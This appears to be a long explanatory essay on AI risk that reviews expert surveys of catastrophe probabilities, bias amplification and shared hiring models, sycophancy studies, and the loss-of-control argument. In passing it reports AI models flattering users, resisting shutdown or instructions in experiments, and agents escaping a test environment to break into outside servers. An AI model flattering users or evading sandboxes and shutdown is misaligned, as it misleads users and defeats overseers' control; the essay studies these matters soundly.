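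### Who answers

Critics and defenders also argue about which of the two surveys represents researchers better. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. UCL's response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 (4.3%). Grace compares her 15% with UCL's "4%", which exaggerates the gap. It is fairer to compare the 14% who reached AI Impacts' last question with UCL's 5.3%. AI Impacts paid participants $50 and UCL paid them nothing, which probably explains part of the difference.

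Grace tested whether people who fear AI were keener to take part in the AI Impacts survey by looking only at participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so people already interested in the subject can't have produced that figure. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.

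That test doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who declined to take part because they objected to the questions. Based on a very small informal poll, Grace says they might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks the true share is lower. Suppose the share is 10%, all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the participants. There would then be about 1,570 objectors out of 18,459 people, and the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which AI Impacts reports is also 5%. There would have to be far more objectors to change the result much.

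Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the six venues don't include the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers would probably say more about discrimination and less about extinction. She also suspects that busy senior researchers ignore survey emails, as she did, and that those who reply are more junior. Grace's test can't rule out either bias. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. People who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many optimists.

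Polling a much more selective group produces very different numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, most of them leading figures in AI safety and related fields, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is small rarely devote their careers to it, so this poll is useful for learning what the safety community thinks but is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

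Even this group leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into addressing the danger of misaligned AI taking over, but 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The question was about changes to current spending, so they may have considered misaligned AI the bigger danger but thought that work on it already had enough money and staff.

People who come to hear about the danger of AI can give higher estimates of it than specialists do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people was already between 40% and 60%. Afterwards it was between 60% and 80%. Respondents had to assume that AI companies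 would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates, but most of the gap between this audience and AI Impacts' researchers must come from who chose to attend. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate after the talk and two lowered it.

Newer figures from a broad group of researchers would help, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys in a July forum thread, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

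Researchers may have become more worried since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In 2023, only 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. But the 2023 question was about all AI projects worldwide, and a researcher could want to slow a few leading companies without wanting to slow everyone else, so we can't tell from the two surveys how many people changed their minds.

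### What a panel of risk specialists expects by 2030

The surveys described so far asked about one very large danger, or about whatever came to mind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of harm over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The method is meant to clear up misunderstandings without letting the most famous expert decide the outcome. The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 members completed all three.

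For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take sensible, affordable precautions.

If nothing changes, the panel expects the most severe harm from these five risks:

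| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that the order means little. The first category is also very broad. It includes AI that is good at deception or at designing weapons, whether the harm comes from a criminal, misalignment or an accident, so an expert who fears terrorists and one who fears rogue AI could both have rated it highly.

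The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe within five years. Its threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower than the one behind the AI Impacts figures, so the two can't be compared directly, though the panel's result sounds far more alarming. The threshold is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. A cyberattack that caused $101 billion in losses and killed nobody would count. Treating the first two thresholds as equal also values a human life at $100,000, far less than governments in rich countries use when assessing safety rules. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not match. During testing they had to raise the financial one from $10 billion because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

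The Delphi study also compares its results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Those forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The gap between the two sets of estimates is very large, and there is no way to tell how much of it comes from the different death thresholds and how much from the different people making the estimates. Many of the Delphi experts work on AI harms for a living, some nominated themselves, and each estimated only the risks in their own specialty, which they may think more dangerous than other people do.

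It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one figure. If each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and they were all independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because the risks are not independent. A single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability and a result of careless competition. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than that of the most likely one, 21.5%.

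The panel's estimates of how much precautions would help may be more useful than the probabilities, since the experts used the same loose threshold with and without precautions. They estimated that sensible precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition from about 17% to 7%, and of one caused by misaligned AI from about 17% to 9%. But five risks stayed above 10% even with precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. One expert thought the centralisation of power would be especially hard to reduce, because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

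All the experts, whatever their field, also picked the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), the centralisation of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). No risk came close to being every expert's main fear, which was also true of the UCL answers. The choices did not always match the severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity.

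### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One set of questions was about AI causing a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. This threshold is far stricter than the Delphi study's.

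The panel gave separate estimates for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe:

| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

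Rapid progress makes a catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one could happen.

These forecasts don't isolate the effect of speed, because the two worlds also differ in how powerful AI has become by 2030. An expert might fear AI that outperforms the best people no matter how long it took to build. In the slow world, AI could still reach that level in the seventy years after 2030, yet the experts think that world is five times safer through 2100. They must believe either that AI may never become so powerful there, or that the extra time would make it much safer if it did.

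The median expert also attributes 67% of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The experts expect Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid, compared with $46 billion if it is slow. They also see roughly a one-in-four chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

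### Why the public expects fewer disasters than experts do

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The median member of the public gave it 35%.

The public is generally gloomier about AI than experts are. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an April 2025 Pew Research Center comparison of the US public with 1,013 AI experts, in which the experts were more optimistic but both groups wanted more regulation. They found a similar gap in Britain. Only 9% of the researchers they surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey.

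Superforecasters gave an even higher figure, and they lack the reason AI experts might have to exaggerate the power of their own technology. A likelier explanation than exaggeration is that being gloomy about AI is different from expecting a disaster. A person's overall view of AI depends on its benefits as well as its harms, and researchers and the public disagree most about the benefits. In the same British survey, 36% of the public did not believe that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

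In a survey by Bao and colleagues (2025), 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Someone with this view could expect AI to cause a deadly accident and still be glad it exists, much as most people feel about cars. Similarly, among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

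The disaster in LEAP's question is also less dramatic than it may sound. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and 2050 is a long way off. The forecasters thought such an event most likely to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with deliberate attacks on people further down the list. Members of the public may have pictured something closer to a film about killer robots and judged it unlikely. Small differences in yearly risk also add up. If the chance of such an event is the same every year, *p*, the chance of at least one in the 24.5 years between the survey and the end of 2050 is

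$$1 - (1-p)^{24.5}$$

The experts' 62% is equivalent to a 3.9% chance each year, and the public's 35% to a 1.7% chance each year. The experts' implied yearly risk is therefore a little over twice the public's.

The order is reversed for extinction. In 2023 polls by Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at 15%, while AI researchers that year gave 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years. The public's answers for a disaster that kills 50 people and one that kills everybody are therefore much closer together than the experts'. The polls differ in date and wording, but we would expect this pattern if many people answer both questions from a general feeling about AI, while experts pay more attention to the size of the disaster.

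## AI that copies and magnifies human flaws

The first of the five accounts of the danger begins with people's own faults. It is seldom anyone's greatest fear: discrimination came tenth of the sixteen concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, and 4.5% of the researchers in the UCL survey named bias as their main worry. But researchers can test much of it on systems that already exist, which is harder to do for a future takeover. The argument has five premises:

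1. AI systems learn from what people write, do and reward.
2. That record contains prejudice, error, flattery and deceit, along with everything else.
3. Training keeps some of these flaws and strengthens others.
4. One system then advises or judges millions of people.
5. Its output changes how people think and what later systems learn.

If all five hold, a small human fault can come back larger and in more places. The first two are the easiest to establish.

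### What systems pick up from people

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) studied a word embedding learned from ordinary web text. A word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The paper compared the embedding with results from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. People pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with them, and flowers were also closer than insects to pleasant words in the embedding. The embedding also reproduced the associations about race and gender that psychologists had found in people.

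Some of what the embedding had learned was true, such as which jobs more women hold. The same procedure produced harmless preferences, prejudices and accurate statistics, and no one can tell them apart from the numbers alone. Even the accurate statistics can do damage. Knowing that most nurses are women helps a program predict the next word of a novel, but it is no reason to turn down a man who applies for a nursing job.

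This result suggests that a system can acquire human biases from everyday language without anybody intending it. We can't infer from it how prejudiced a current chatbot is, because word embeddings are much simpler than today's chatbots.

Other systems learn from what people do. The hiring company pymetrics had job applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that the company then trained a model for each client to tell the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people. If the client had always hired one type of person, the model could learn to recommend more of that type, whether or not they were the best at the job.

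### How a 70/30 pattern becomes 100/0

Copying alone would leave a bias the same size. To see how training can enlarge it, suppose that 70% of the managers in a company's records are men, and that a system must guess a manager's sex from a description that gives no clue. If it guesses "man" every time, it is right 70% of the time. If it guesses "man" 70% of the time, to match the records, it is right only this often:

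$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

A developer who scores the system on accuracy alone will end up with one that always guesses that a manager is a man, which leaves out the 30% of managers who are women. This requires only an uncertain question and a score that counts correct guesses. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that Zhao and colleagues found in 2017 that image-recognition models showed more gender bias than the pictures they had learned from.

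In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) described a laboratory experiment in which an AI copied and magnified a human bias. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

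To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the network again on other labels:

| Labels the network learned from | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, tilted slightly towards "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

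A bias of 50 points means that the network answered "more sad" every time. With random labels, the faces gave no information about the right answer, so the network did best by always giving the more common one, just like the system that guesses a manager's sex. When the faces nearly always indicated the right answer, the bias didn't grow. So we should expect bias to be amplified most in decisions that are hard to predict from the evidence. Who will turn out to be a good employee is surely harder to predict than whether twelve faces look sad.

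The network trained on people's answers was five times as biased as the people but slightly more accurate, at 66% against 63%, so a buyer who checked only its accuracy would have seen an improvement.

Language models don't have to exaggerate in this way. In pre-training, developers score a model on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and not on whether its top guess was right. If 70% of sentences continue with "he" and 30% with "she", a model that gives "he" the probability *q* has an average score of

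$$0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

This is highest when *q* is 0.7, so the model learns the pattern at its original strength. The exaggeration can return when a user asks for the most likely answer, or when post-training rewards one kind of answer over others.

Image generators can be badly skewed as well. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men, although only 44.3% of US financial managers are men of any race. They compared the results with the workforce, though, not with the pictures the system learned from. Photos of managers on the web may have been just as skewed, in which case the system copied that skew without magnifying it.

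### One model in place of many

Human recruiters have biases too, but not all the same ones. Suppose Ruth is well qualified and applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects good candidates 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model, it is one in ten. The average number of wrongful rejections per candidate is the same in both cases, half a rejection for every five applications. The shared model piles them all onto the same people.

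This can happen even when the employers' mistakes only partly overlap. If half of each employer's mistakes come from a flaw common to all five, all five will reject about one good candidate in twenty, 5,000 times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

Buying models from different companies may not help much, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as AI improves.

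*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among fifteen models. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models explain part of that, but the vote would have cancelled out most of their mistakes if those mistakes had been independent.

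Bommasani and colleagues looked for shared rejections among real job applicants. They obtained records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by pymetrics. Of those who applied for ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average it turned down 41.8% of applications. Ten independent decisions at that rate would all go against an applicant about this often:

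$$0.418^{10} \approx 0.016\%$$

That is roughly one person in 6,000, though the calculation is crude because rejection rates differ between positions. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. If someone played badly because they had flu, the same results counted in all their applications during that period.

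The 4% were not necessarily treated wrongly. Ten careful recruiters working separately might all turn down a candidate who suits none of the jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance at work. For comparison, they use an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the rejections were distributed about as they would be if each decision were independent. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for everyone to reject. Real applicants vary in strength, so some of the clustering in their rejections would probably have appeared even if the employers had not shared software.

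When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so no one was shut out completely. But in a simulation of realistic job searches, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Five employers with five jobs to fill will hire five people whatever software they use, so a shared model changes who is left out but not how many. A candidate rejected by one employer also won't necessarily be rejected by all, because someone the shared model ranks second can lose the first job and get the next. The one-in-ten figure for Ruth depends on each employer rejecting everyone below a fixed score.

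They are right that shared software doesn't by itself put more people out of work. But it still matters who is left out, because one person who can't find work for two years is probably worse off than several who each wait a few months. The objection also applies only where the number of places is fixed. If a popular chatbot gives a million people the same wrong medical advice, nobody else gets better advice as a result.

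### When people learn from the machine

Glickman and Sharot went on to test whether a biased system makes people more biased. Another 50 people first judged the faces alone and called 49.9% of the sets "more sad", which is almost exactly right. Then, over 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the biased network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer in each round, drifted to 56.3% "more sad" on average, and to 61.4% in the last block of rounds. People who did the same task with answers from other people showed no drift.

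People also deferred to AI more often than to other people. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but only 11% of those with another person. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as AI answers, people changed their minds 32% of the time. When they presented the network's answers as a person's, that fell to 17%. Much of the network's influence therefore came from people believing it was AI.

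The effect also appeared in social judgements. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, and 38% of the time afterwards. The choices of a control group who looked at abstract patterns instead hardly changed.

Glickman and Sharot's face experiment tested only one round of what they call a feedback loop, from people to AI and back to people, so it doesn't show that the bias keeps growing. They did not train a second network on the newly biased participants to see if it would be more biased than the first, and they don't know how long the effect on people lasts. The same mechanism can also make people more accurate. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was heading right, and practice with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The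 participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, when both had influenced them equally, so people may be slow to notice a bias they are picking up.

AI output can also reach later systems directly, when people publish AI-written text and developers collect it as training data. There is weaker evidence that chatbots are changing how people speak. Communications of the ACM reports that chatbots' phrases are becoming more common in daily conversation, but one of its examples is "sounds good", which people said long before chatbots existed.

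### AI that tells people what they want to hear

Flattery is a flaw that users may encourage. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with users or praises them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models on requests for personal advice. On ordinary questions, human advisers endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than people did, is easy to misread as a much smaller gap. The Decoder reports that even the least sycophantic model was 38 percentage points above the human figure.

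Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because any disagreement with the forum on these posts would look like leniency, even from a judge who was sometimes harsher than the forum on other posts.

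In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they had been right (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by half a point). The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Everyone in the comparison got advice from a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the candid chatbot making people doubt themselves, rather than from the sycophantic one making them surer.

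Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were more eager to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' approval, or that wants customers to return, therefore has a reason to keep the flattery. Dohnány et al. propose that flattery could seriously harm vulnerable people through a feedback loop in which a chatbot's agreement strengthens a user's false belief, the user states it more firmly, and the chatbot agrees again. They do not measure how often this happens.

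### Where the flattery comes from

The usual explanation for why AI models flatter users is that human raters prefer flattering answers, so reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to give them. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this accounts for at most part of the flattery. Both compared versions of open models that developers had published from different stages of training.

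Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three such models on three tests. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample requests paired with good answers, comes between pre-training and training on people's preferences. By the end of fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. On the test of personal advice, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pre-training and between 75% and 84% after fine-tuning, and their scores changed little after that. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

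Later stages of training can still increase sycophancy. After preference training, one model went through a stage that rewards answers a computer can check, and its tendency to echo users' opinions rose by almost 12 points. An increase at that stage is surprising, and it suggests that developers can't prevent sycophancy by fixing any one stage.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that other researchers had treated as one. The first is deference to a claim in the question, such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B." Every model did this straight after pre-training, and gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source. The second is dropping a correct answer because the user objects. Models rarely did this after pre-training, but all of them did it more after post-training.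 When the user named another answer, most models dropped high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. If they had been treating the objection as evidence, they should have kept the high-confidence answers more often.

The two studies' findings on giving in to objections conflict. In Yang and colleagues' test, models dropped correct answers more often straight after pre-training than after fine-tuning. But that test used increasingly strong objections, ending with citations, while Yao and colleagues' plainest objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." A model that has only learned to continue text might well follow a well-argued objection with a concession, because people often concede at that point.

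Sycophancy therefore only partly fits the argument. Deference seems to come from human text, but it isn't always a flaw, since professors are usually right about their own subject. Giving in to an objection that comes with no reasons is worse, and if Yao and colleagues are right, models learn to do this mostly from the examples and rewards that developers choose.

### Whether AI could inherit human motives

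A stronger version of the argument holds that AI may also learn human motives. Human writing is full of people who want power, fear death and lie to get their way. To predict such text well, a model has to learn how these people behave. Post-training then shapes the model into a helpful assistant, but the other patterns may remain and appear in unfamiliar situations. On this view, an AI might try to dominate people or resist being switched off because it learned that behavior from human writing.

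Some indirect evidence supports the early steps. Both sycophancy papers cite Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who searched inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to personality traits. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, the pattern for sycophancy appears very early in pre-training and remains unchanged in the finished model. If the same is true of a desire for power, post-training may hide it without removing it.

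But a model can represent a motive without having it, just as a novelist can describe a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Any model that can write a convincing Macbeth must represent ambition somewhere, whether or not it is ambitious. People's fear of death comes from evolution rather than reading, and a model trained on text about that fear doesn't go through the process that produced it.

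This reply is less comforting than it sounds, because a system could do harm by imitating ambition without having any. An AI agent that copies what a cornered character in a thriller would do may delete the same files as one that wants to survive. But the reply does undermine the assumption that an AI will act on whatever its training text contains. That text also describes many people who step down when asked, so anyone making the argument needs to explain why training would favour the tyrants.

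Some AIs have resisted their instructions in experiments, but this behaviour alone doesn't show that they inherited a human motive. Whatever it has read, a system with almost any goal may resist being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching the goal. The sycophancy results are a reason for caution, since giving in to users looks very human but seems to arise mainly in post-training. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one without stories about power and survival, and compare how they act. If both resisted equally, human text would not be the explanation.

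### Comparing AI with the people it replaces

An employer who gives up a biased model will probably go back to biased recruiters, so a fair test compares the AI with those recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan note that algorithms could reduce bias but that many people doubt they will.

The hiring data don't settle whether AI models discriminate more than employers do. Pymetrics' models failed the usual US test for discrimination in 10.6% of positions, meaning that Black applicants were selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, by more than chance would explain. The experiment with invented applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the experiment compared applications designed to be equally strong, while the four-fifths test compares real groups, who may differ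 in other ways.

How serious the worry is depends on whether the AI can learn from correct answers that are independent of human opinion. When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on the true mix of faces, it was 96% accurate and nearly unbiased, far better than the people. An AI that learns to spot tumours from biopsy results could improve on doctors in the same way. The worry is much stronger for a model that learns who is a "good employee" from past hires, because it has no such answers to learn from.

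### Correcting bias and passing on virtues

Defenders of AI can also point out that a model is easier to examine than a thousand recruiters, because an auditor can run it on any number of test cases. Hedden and Raghavan count this in favour of a single shared model, because its ranking leads directly to the outcome, while the results of many interacting models are hard to trace. Some flaws can also be corrected. By 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed some gender stereotypes from word embeddings while keeping harmless associations.

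Pymetrics is a useful test of this defence because it tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its games included no questions about race. Across all positions together, it recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, well within the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that some failed the rule. A quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software lets a vendor pool data from several employers, which could hide this kind of problem.

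So bias in a model can be corrected if somebody looks for it in the right place and has access to the data. Public pressure may not be enough to make that happen, partly because a job candidate whom a model rejects will usually see only the rejection email. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States and found that most knew about faults visible in AI's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems at earlier stages, such as how developers collect and use data.

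The last objection is that human writing also contains kindness, honesty and a long record of people arguing against prejudice, and AI learns from these too. Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the word-embedding study, suggests in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should accept bias as part of language and set explicit rules for which biases a system may act on. The article compares this to parents teaching children to be fair. The comparison holds in one respect, because many children grow up fair despite hearing plenty of prejudice.

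But good examples in the training text don't cancel out the bad ones. A system can be courteous to every applicant and still reject people it should accept. Which traits the system shows depends on what developers reward. The sycophancy experiments show how the wrong reward can turn virtues such as tact and encouragement into faults. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that had too much of both.

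## Loss of control over AI systems

An AI system that had learned no human vices could still be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal and nobody could stop it. A goal in this sense is just an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, as a chess program's moves steer towards winning. It requires no feelings or wishes. The argument that people could permanently lose control of AI has five premises:

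1. AI systems will exceed people in the abilities that bring power.
2. Developers won't be able to set these systems' goals reliably, or to check what the goals are.
3. Resources and continued operation help with many different goals, so the systems will tend to seek them.
4. People will give the systems room to act.
5. People will fail to correct them in time.

Stephen Omohundro made an early case for the third premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a similar argument in six steps and estimates the probability of each. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the most extreme conclusion, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

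### Which abilities matter

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that can make plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Such systems wouldn't have to be better than people at everything. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build them.

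AI models have already become much better at hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the models also got into OpenAI's own internal systems.

Carlsmith considers one popular argument for fearing such abilities suggestive but weak: the fate of chimpanzees depends on people because people are cleverer. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they don't control what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas developers shape the AI they build. An AI that outperforms the best individual hacker could still lose to a security team with its own AI tools. The first premise therefore depends partly on the second, because people will be much harder to overpower if they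 can trust the AI on their side.

### Setting a goal and checking it

Training rewards what a system does, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The program learned to run right, and it kept running right when the researchers moved the coin. Until then, nobody could have told by watching it play whether its goal was to reach the coin or to run right. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners.

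Such mistakes would matter less if a very intelligent system worked out the right goals for itself. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it need not do so, because almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith points out that the thesis only concerns what is possible in principle, so intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice.

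In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that is only good at finding means to a fixed end could have any goal, but it might not be able to outwit humanity. A system with general human intelligence might outwit us, but it could also think about its goal and reject it as foolish.

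A powerful AI might not pursue a silly goal forever, but an AI that rejects one goal won't necessarily adopt another that people like. It could also understand why people object to its plan and carry it out anyway, as intelligent criminals do. And if an AI can revise its goals, developers have even less control over what it ends up pursuing.

Other writers support the second premise by counting possible goals. For every goal that developers intend, countless others would produce the same behaviour in training, so training will probably produce one of those. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work on new data. Countless mathematical functions fit any set of training pictures but give nonsense for new ones, yet networks usually classify new pictures well, because training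 favours some functions over others. They are right that we learn little from counting goals unless we know which ones training favours. We have to find that out by experiment, and the coin experiment shows that training sometimes favours the wrong goal.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks better design could solve the problem. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks those with the lowest "cost". Engineers would build in the basic costs, including costs for unsafe behaviour, and learning couldn't change them. This would make the system's goal much easier to inspect than a language model's. But somebody would still have to define harm in a way that works in unforeseen situations, and the costs would only have an effect if the system predicted harm correctly.

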